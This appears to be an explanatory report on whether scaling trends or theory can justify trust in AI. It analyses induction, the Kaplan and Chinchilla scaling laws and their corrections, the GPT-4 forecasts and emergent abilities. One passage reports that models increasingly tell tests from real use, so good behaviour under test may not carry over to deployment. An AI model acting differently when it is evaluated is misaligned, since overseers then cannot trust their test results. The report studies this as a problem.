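# Scaling and empirical iteration versus theoretical understanding as routes to trustworthy AI

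## What trusting an AI system requires, and what a trend can show

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Much of the progress in language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, has come from scaling. Developers follow measured trends that relate a model's size to its performance, and they correct faults as testing reveals them. Very little theory explains why these methods work. Some researchers think the record of success is a good reason to continue the same way. Others object that AI now matters too much in medicine and public life for anyone to build it without knowing why it behaves as it does. The disagreement stems from an old problem in the philosophy of science, which is when a pattern that held in the observed cases gives reason to expect it in the next one.

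### How a language model is made, and what a power law is

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the main training run, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), such a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses.

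The training run reduces the loss, which is the model's average penalty per token. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a penalty of 4.6.

At this stage the network can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers then shape its behavior through post-training. They show it examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specification, then watch for problems after release and issue updates. This cycle of empirical iteration has become more important since January 2025, as gains in capability have come increasingly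 from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest run has a loss of 4 and every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%. If C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's, then the loss is 4 × C^(−0.0458).

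| Compute (C) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 |

On logarithmic scales these points lie on a straight line, and it is very tempting to extend it. The formulas that Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues fitted to real models, which the next section covers, belong to this family. Even in this toy version, halving the loss takes almost four million times the compute. And because the loss is an average, the line doesn't show which tokens the larger model will still get wrong.

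### Capable, good on average, trustworthy

Trust can depend on what a system is able to do, how well it performs on average, how badly it performs at worst, and what happens when part of it fails. A home cook who once made a perfect soufflé is capable of making one. A bus line whose buses run two minutes late on average is good by that measure, but a passenger with a plane to catch cares more about the worst morning of the month. People trust lifts partly because millions of rides have been uneventful and partly because they know what happens when a part breaks. The cables can carry several times the permitted load, and a mechanical brake grips the rails if the car descends too fast.

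"Trustworthy" here means that there is good reason to expect a system to act as intended in the conditions where people will use it, including rare, hostile and new ones. A system that never has a serious fault would still not meet this definition if nobody had good reason beforehand to expect that.

These three things are less closely linked in language models than in people. Someone who can answer graduate-level science questions can almost certainly count the cups on a table. Bengio and colleagues call AI ability "jagged" because leading systems do well on expert-level questions but still struggle to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A system's success on a hard task therefore does not show that it can do an easy one. They also describe an evaluation gap, in which results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be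 in practice, and report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. This second finding is the more serious one for trust, because good behaviour under test may then depend on the model being tested.

### The two routes, and the quarrel over alchemy

Iteration means finding faults in a system and fixing them. Because developers work on the real system, with all its complications, they can find faults that no theorist would have thought of, and they can fix a fault without being able to explain it. But they can only fix faults they have observed, and someone who patches a fault without understanding it may not know which other cases the patch covers.

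Where a theory exists, testers can use it to predict a system's faults, including dangers nobody has encountered yet. It can also show that some class of failure cannot happen. But good theories tend to concern simple systems, and a theory whose assumptions the real system violates can give false confidence.

"Theory" also covers achievements of very different strength. A harbour master with decades of records can draw up a tide table without knowing why there are tides, but this fitted regularity applies only to that harbour. An account of mechanism, in this case the pull of the moon and sun on a body of water of a certain shape, also supports predictions for a harbour nobody has measured. A mathematician can go further and prove that a sorting program returns a correctly ordered list for every possible input, provided the computer executes it faithfully. Scaling laws are fitted regularities,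 like the tide table. It is an open question whether researchers will find an account of mechanism for neural networks, and the research programme known as learning mechanics is one attempt.

The dispute became explicit in 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called machine learning alchemy. He was speaking as he and Ben Recht accepted a test-of-time award for an older paper of theirs. His charge, as Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises it, was that the field had come to rely on tricks that work well in practice but that researchers understand very poorly. The blog post also mentions using the alchemy comparison to teach cryptography, where it describes the period before Claude Shannon's mathematical theory and the public-key methods of Diffie and Hellman. The parallel is telling because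 a cipher can work for years on ordinary traffic and then be broken by the first person who attacks it cleverly.

Rahimi's proposed remedies were milder than his metaphor. *Google AI Expert*, a news article about a later talk, reports that he and several colleagues proposed evaluating an algorithm by its parts, deleting the parts one at a time to see whether the whole still works, and running basic sanity tests on the output. These are all experiments that a committed empiricist could adopt.

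In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but pointed out that the telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that this happens because theorists study simple phenomena until a complicated one becomes practically important. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. By his account, the field dropped neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because their training was not guaranteed to converge on a solution. Researchers favoured methods with proofs instead, which he compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light despite knowing they were dropped elsewhere.

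LeCun's argument is strong as an argument about invention, because a rule against methods without theory would have ruled out the field's most productive idea. It is much weaker as an argument about trust, though LeCun did not set out to make that argument. His examples are all devices that worked before anyone could explain them, and they don't show how the people who used them could tell when the devices would fail.

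In *The Bitter Lesson*, which became the standard text for the scaling side, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. A chess program built on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton argued that building in human knowledge helps in the short term but later holds progress back.

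People who cite Sutton's essay often leave out two points. Sutton gives a reason for the trend to continue, the exponentially falling cost of computation, so his argument does not rest only on past successes. He also objects specifically to building researchers' knowledge into a system, and nothing in his chess example counts against understanding a system once it is finished. Sutton does call the contents of minds irredeemably complex, and if that is also true of trained networks, their mechanisms will be hard to explain. That would be a problem for theory, but a record of successes would still not be evidence about rare failures.

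*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) tries to identify the limits of Sutton's lesson. It claims that scale helps where the rules stay fixed, as in board games or protein folding, and backfires where they shift, as in medicine and finance. On this view, scaling laws describe performance only on a fixed distribution of data. One of the paper's tests uses 68,546 intensive-care stays from 2008 to 2019 and measures the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 on later patients, while a simple statistical model with expert-chosen inputs stayed between 0.716 and 0.739 throughout.

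Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because it was steadier. But the neural network's worst result, 0.740, is still slightly better than the simple model's best. Some of the network's drop from 0.954 may be overfitting, since that score comes from data it had trained on. In a wider comparison, the proposed rule picked the better type of model in 13 of 15 fields, but the author describes that comparison as exploratory, and it leaves out language modelling. The evidence usefully illustrates that the simple model's score on familiar data was a good predictor of its score on later patients and the network's was a poor one, but it does not show that small models deserve more trust.

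### What licenses an extrapolation

LeCun and Sutton both appeal to a record, but the length of a record does not determine how far we can generalize from it. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton (2003) compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples do. Chemistry textbooks rely on the first after measurements on a few samples, but nobody should rely on the second. The difference comes from facts about the two materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

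Norton, a philosopher of science, concludes from such cases that no universal rule of induction exists. Each inference is justified by facts about its particular subject and is only as good as those facts. Even the bismuth inference holds only "generally", since some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. The theory also makes the jibe about alchemy more precise. Norton observes that before Lavoisier and modern chemistry, it was quite hard to know which properties would be the same in every sample of a substance. An alchemist could have a recipe that worked without knowing whether it would work on the next batch.

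Extrapolating a trend line requires the same kind of licence. The invented losses above fit the formula 4 × C^(−0.0458), but they also very nearly fit 1.5 + 2.5 × C^(−0.0757). Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, the two formulas differ by less than 1%. At a billionfold increase, the first gives a loss of 1.55 and the second gives 2.02, and the second never falls below 1.5 with any amount of compute. The usual advice is to prefer the simpler curve, but Norton argues that what counts as simple depends on facts people already believe about the subject. Here the relevant fact is that nobody can always predict the next word of a text. The loss must therefore have a floor above zero, which favours the second formula but does not show where the floor is.

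A few measurements can establish the melting point of bismuth but not of wax, because "wax" covers many different substances. The loss of language models that one developer trains by one recipe on one body of text may be comparable to the melting point of bismuth. Conduct after post-training seems closer to the melting point of wax, because "language model" covers systems with different data, rewards and safeguards.

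*The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, is sympathetic to his pluralism but argues that the central controversies about induction depend on judgements about the proper standards and aims of inference. This objection has some force for AI. How often a system fails is a fact, but whether the evidence is good enough to put that system in a hospital also depends on how much harm people are prepared to risk.

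"Extrapolation" can mean extending a trend beyond the data or applying a claim from one domain to another, and *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) separates the two. Trusting a new AI system usually requires both, because the model is larger than its predecessors and its users will not behave like its testers.

The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* is about the second move. Trott's review, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes the central difficulty. Researchers who cannot test a substance on humans test it on rats and extrapolate from the results. To justify this, they must show that rats and humans are alike in the respects that matter. If showing this requires already knowing how the substance acts in humans, the rat experiment is unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

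His solution is to compare the mechanism in the two populations only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the answer. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the effect in mice. Population studies linked aflatoxins to cancer in humans but did not settle whether they caused it. To find out whether humans were more like rats or mice, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poison extremely effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers also found that the poison damaged DNA in human cells in the laboratory in the same way as in the cells of living rats. They could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for humans without dosing a person or tracing the whole mechanism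 in one.

Work on drug development supports the same conclusion. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four strategies and finds extrapolation more reliable the more directly a strategy establishes that the mechanisms are similar. How much similarity is needed depends on the conclusion. Khosrowi points out that arguing that a treatment will have some effect in a new population takes less than predicting the size of the effect. Similarly, the claim that an AI model will sometimes err in use is easy to support, but the claim that it will err less than once in 100,000 uses requires detailed knowledge of what those uses will be.

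The circle also arises in AI. Developers test a system to learn how it will behave in use, but to know that the tests resemble use, they would already have to know how it behaves in use. A developer is better off than the toxicologist in one respect, since no ethical rule forbids opening up a network and measuring every part of it. But the developer mostly lacks the toxicologist's list of stages worth comparing.

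Using an AI system can also change the conditions it was tested under. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Nearly everyone gained at first. Then landowners found that the quicker harvest made it worth renting machines, and the labourers' wages suffered. A forecast from the first season would have been accurate only until the project changed the village.

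### Four questions to put to a trend

Anyone who wants to base trust on a measured record can draw four questions from these arguments. Neither Norton nor Steel gives such a list, and the selection and order are this report's own. The order matters somewhat, because a precise measurement of the wrong quantity is useless.

1. **Is the measured quantity the one that matters?** Loss measures the prediction of text. A person who asks a model about a drug dose wants a true answer, and the link between the two needs evidence of its own.

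2. **Do the tested conditions cover those of use?** This is where Steel's circle bites. Hostile users make it worse. Norton remarks that no system for beating a casino can be reliable, because the casino designs its games to defeat every system, and people who set out to break a model's safeguards are in the casino's position.

3. **Is the measurement precise enough for the failure rate that can be tolerated?** A hundred faultless trials are decent evidence against a fault that strikes one time in ten. They are almost no evidence against one that strikes one time in a million. The tolerable rate is a matter of norms, and it differs between a program that sorts holiday photographs and one that controls an infusion pump.

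4. **What reason is there for the pattern to persist, or what margin if it does not?** A reason might be a fact of Norton's licensing kind, or a mechanism that the old and new cases share. Where neither is available, an engineer can still leave a margin, as the makers of lifts do with cables and brakes, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) can rest on one. For an AI agent a margin could be as plain as a rule, enforced outside the model, that it cannot spend money or delete files until a person approves, so that a wrong forecast about its conduct costs little.

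## Predicting training loss: Kaplan 2020 and Chinchilla 2022

Extrapolation has worked better for training loss than for almost anything else about language models. In 2020 a group based mostly at OpenAI fitted formulas to the losses of small models and used them to recommend how to build much larger ones. Two years later a group at DeepMind did the same with bigger models and gave quite different advice. Loss had kept falling as models grew, but laboratories had been building them too large and training them on too little text.

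### Kaplan's three laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Their parameter counts left out the embeddings, a table of numbers that turns each token into a form the network can process, and this omission turned out to matter.

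They found three power laws. Each holds when the other two quantities are plentiful enough not to be the bottleneck:

- loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each), divided as well as possible between size and data

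The exponents are small, so large increases in scale reduce the loss only slightly. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. But the trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and little else seemed to affect the loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. As the models improved on the kind of text they were trained on, they also improved on books and Wikipedia, which they had not trained on, though their loss there stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

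The practical advice came from asking how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment to the parameters, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a given C, a developer can therefore train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model size with the lowest loss grew as C^0.73, which leaves only C^0.27 for data. They concluded that model size may matter more than the amount of data.

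"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offered no solid theory for any of its laws, and warned that without one it is difficult to know when to trust them. It also estimated where they had to fail. If a developer follows the paper's advice on allocating compute far enough, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for so little text. The two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, which is about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. The paper described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021, used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations.

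### Hoffmann's three methods

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens.

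The training-curve method trains models of various sizes, each size for four different lengths of time, and identifies the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

The fixed-budget method trains models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough data. At each budget, loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases. A line fitted through the lowest points of the nine curves gave an optimal model size proportional to C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

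The formula method fits a single equation to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss from unpredictability in text that no model can remove. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann's law has a floor, unlike Kaplan's laws, and the two invented curves in the previous section differ in the same way.

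The advice follows from the formula. Because D = C/(6N), increasing N reduces the size term and increases the data term. Their sum is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving for N shows that the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With the constants before rounding, that exponent is 0.46. All three methods therefore gave the result that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

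To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues spent roughly Gopher's compute on a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla, which read more than four times as much text. The formula predicts their losses like this:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
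| Data term, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's problem is its data term, which is almost five times its size term. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters, which raises the loss by 0.031, but its extra training text lowers the loss by 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 means that Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability about 6% higher than Gopher does, on (geometric) average.

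The second decimal place is not very reliable. Using the constants to four digits instead of two changes the predictions to 1.97 and 1.92. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute by the 6ND estimate, though trimming its data to equalize compute still gives 1.94 with the two-digit constants.

Suppose now that a developer has 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

| Advice | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
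| Kaplan: N grows as C^0.73 | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| Hoffmann: N grows as C^0.50 | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

Both papers describe the same kind of curve, and their advice is hard to tell apart over a small increase in compute. Scaling up from Chinchilla to 100 times its compute, however, Kaplan's advice gives a model nearly three times as large as Hoffmann's, which needs nearly three times the compute for every answer. By Hoffmann's formula, Kaplan's split between model size and data would reach a loss of 1.83, while growing both equally would reach 1.81. Equal growth would reach 1.83 with only 40 times Chinchilla's compute, so following Kaplan's advice would waste more than half the training compute.

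Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues were somewhat cautious about this result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which made its training data more likely to include the test passages. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokeniser, and the researchers had only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most of the exams and puzzles they tried, where they thought such overlap was less of a concern.

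### Why two careful fits disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's runs all followed a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens, so a loss measured early in a run came from a model whose learning rate was still high. They argued that this made short training look worse than it was. The explanation was plausible, and they showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

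Two papers tested the explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounted for very little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked mostly with algebra and published numbers. Embeddings can make up most of a small model's parameters, but their share is negligible in a large one. In the relation they fitted to Chinchilla's family of models, a network with 1.5 billion other parameters has about 54 million in its embeddings, and one with 1 million other parameters has almost 5 million. Leaving embeddings out therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with the compute budget than it really does.

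They then used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models in Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted parameters Kaplan's way. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used. So if Hoffmann's formula were right, Kaplan's approach would still have produced an exponent close to the 0.73 Kaplan reported. They also trained five tiny models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. For these models, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

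Kaplan and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the embeddings. Doing so made models of different depths fall on a single line. This improved the fit within the measured range but made their advice unreliable outside it.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs on two bodies of web text. Their starting value is higher than Kaplan's published 0.73 because that figure was adjusted for batch size, the amount of text the model reads before each step. Kaplan's raw measurements gave 0.88.

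| Procedure | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the network's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune each model size instead, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer converts the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out this layer's compute understates the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

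Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan et al. used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smaller models should have finished training before the warm-up ended or soon after, so they needed extra text to get through it. As a result, small compute budgets seemed to require a lot of data, and the amount required seemed to grow very slowly as budgets increased.

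The final correction mostly concerned batch size. With about half a million tokens per step, a small model trained on its optimal number of tokens takes only a few hundred steps, which is too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and related settings separately for each model size and recovered Hoffmann's exponent almost exactly, without lowering the learning rate during training.

Both explanations include parameter counting but otherwise differ. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they worked at about Kaplan's scale, while Pearce and Song used roughly a thousandth of that compute. Porian and colleagues also got the right exponent from losses measured partway through runs, yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a diagnosis similar to Hoffmann's, attributing Kaplan's error to extrapolating from early, unfinished training instead of from runs trained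 to convergence.

All of these faults shrink as models grow, because the last layer becomes a small part of the total, a fixed warm-up becomes relatively short, and the choice of settings matters less. The faults were worst in the small runs, which forecasters have to rely on.

### The refit of Hoffmann's formula

Hoffmann's own work contained a smaller mistake of the same type. Its three methods gave similar exponents, but similar exponents can lead to very different forecasts. These are the amounts of text that each method recommends for three sizes of model:

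| Parameters | Training curves | Fixed budgets | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues refitted the formula in 2024. Pearce and Song report that the re-analysis claimed to correct minor errors in the fitting procedure and gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the best model size grows as C^0.51, in line with the other two methods.

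These corrections make little difference in the middle of the data but more difference away from it. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but by a smaller margin than before. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, the refitted formula gives an optimal training set of about 144 trillion tokens, a tenth of the original figure. The estimated waste from following Kaplan's advice also shrinks. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, growing parameters and data equally would need about 73% of the compute to match the loss from Kaplan's split, compared with 40% under the original constants.

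Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated that the formula's exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455 by fitting the formula to random samples of their data. The results of their other two methods fall outside that range, and so does the refit's. Resampling shows how much an estimate depends on which runs were included, but it can't reveal a fault in the fitting procedure, because every sample goes through the same procedure.

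### How the error came to light

Despite all this, loss still fell smoothly with scale, though not quite in a straight line. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the frontier bend slightly, so fits to the smallest and largest budgets gave different predictions. The finding that model size and data should grow equally, which implies an exponent of 0.50, has held up reasonably well across different kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.50 on C4, another web collection, and 0.53 on computer code, and Porian and colleagues found 0.50 and 0.52 on two other collections. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, got 0.58 on one of the collections Porian and colleagues used, possibly because its runs repeated text. This is fairly good evidence that, within one recipe, findings about loss generalize more like the melting point of Norton's bismuth, which is the same across samples, than that of his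 wax, which varies.

A number derived from the law failed when extrapolated beyond the range Kaplan had measured. The missing facts concerned parameter counting and the first few thousand steps of a training run, not language or intelligence.

Finding the error took little compute. For a budget of 10^21 operations, Kaplan's advice implied a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's implied one of about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. Together the two runs used about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train Gopher. The test was decisive because the advice was about how to minimize loss, which is a single number that anyone can compute on held-out text. There is no comparable test for a claim that a model fails less than once in a million uses.

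But a test that takes little compute helps only if someone runs it. Porian and colleagues note that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. One of the largest models of that period, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

### The laws in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use these laws, mainly to check a plan before paying for it. Interconnects' newsletter post *How scaling changes model behavior* describes laboratories training a model part of the way and comparing the results. It presumes that the leading laboratories did this for extremely large models before committing to build the computing clusters. Porian and colleagues fitted their law to small runs, with budgets up to about 2.6 × 10^19 operations. When they extended it more than 20,000-fold,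 it gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, but they knew the answer in advance, so this was a reconstruction. They also made one real forecast, for a run about three times beyond their fitted budgets, and the loss fell on the predicted trend.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is now used beyond its original purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that it is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Most developers also have to pay to run the model for users. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so if Chinchilla had processed 4.2 trillion tokens for users, serving them would have taken as much compute as training it.

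By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 2.6 times the text and 30% more training compute. The smaller model would need half as much compute per token in use, so it would make up the difference after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A developer with many customers should therefore ignore the 20-token rule. This is consistent with the scaling law, because the rule minimizes only training compute.

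The supply of text is another limit. D in the formula means fresh text, and the runs used to fit Hoffmann's law all stopped before completing one pass through their dataset. Chinchilla's training had to repeat its Wikipedia portion, going through it more than three times. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, even the lowest estimate above requires 100 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. Once a developer has to repeat text, the formula needs another term for how much the repeated text helps.

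Researchers are also still arguing about the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error score rises from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it. The alternative's error rises from 0.41 to 2.32. On another version of the same collection, the errors far outside the range are 9.82 for the Chinchilla formula and 1.57 for the alternative. Most of these differences can't be judged from the quality of the fit alone.

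These are all laws of pre-training. People also talk about scaling reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses when answering, but neither has a law with a comparable record. In reinforcement learning, how much a model can learn from an attempt depends on how often it already succeeds, which neither N nor D captures. Progress is usually measured by the share of problems solved, which cannot pass 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten. The developer has to guess where it will flatten while it is still rising.

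Extra compute at answering time can mean longer reasoning or more attempts. In a simple example with invented numbers, a model makes several independent attempts at each problem, and a program recognises correct answers. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success on every problem, ten attempts solve 65% of the problems, and enough attempts solve nearly all of them. Another model might succeed 20% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest. Its single-attempt average is also 10%, but ten attempts solve only 45% of the problems, and no number of attempts will solve more than half. A developer who measured only the single-attempt average could not tell which model it had.

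## From loss to behaviour: abilities, truthfulness and safety benchmarks

A forecast of loss helps a model's users only as far as loss predicts what they want from the model, such as working code and true answers. In 2023 OpenAI published an unusually direct test of whether loss predicts these things.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made before training ended. The easier one was of final loss. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. The report describes the accuracy as high and plots the result on the curve, but it gives no error figure. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's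 size or compute, so nobody outside the company can redo the fit.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Here the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI fitted this law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the report plots, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

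The problems left out of the scaling law matter more than the prediction it got wrong. OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a small model that never solves a problem has no pass rate to extrapolate. The restriction is statistically sensible, but it means the method forecasts improvement only in abilities that small models already show occasionally. A developer worried about a dangerous new ability mostly wants to know about abilities that small models never show.

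OpenAI also named a task it could not have forecast this way. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, even though the outcome pointed the other way. OpenAI's models before GPT-4 did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

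A year earlier, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had collected dozens of cases in which the abilities of larger models could not be predicted from the performance of small ones. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until their scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

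Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

Some of this suddenness can come from the scoring. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. In the hypothetical family of models below, the loss per step halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

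| Parameters (relative) | Loss per step | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would score about 2. A researcher who had only those two models would probably conclude that the family could not do the task, and would be very surprised by the 37% at a thousand times the size. Per-step accuracy, however, rose smoothly with size.

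Multiplying ten probabilities amounts to adding ten losses, so the last column follows exp(−cN^(−a)), where N is relative size, c is 8 and a is 0.30. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the same formula for real tasks, assuming that the loss on every answer token falls towards zero at the same rate. Taking logarithms turns the formula back into a power law, the form OpenAI had fitted to HumanEval using a measure on which this kind of sharp rise becomes a straight line.

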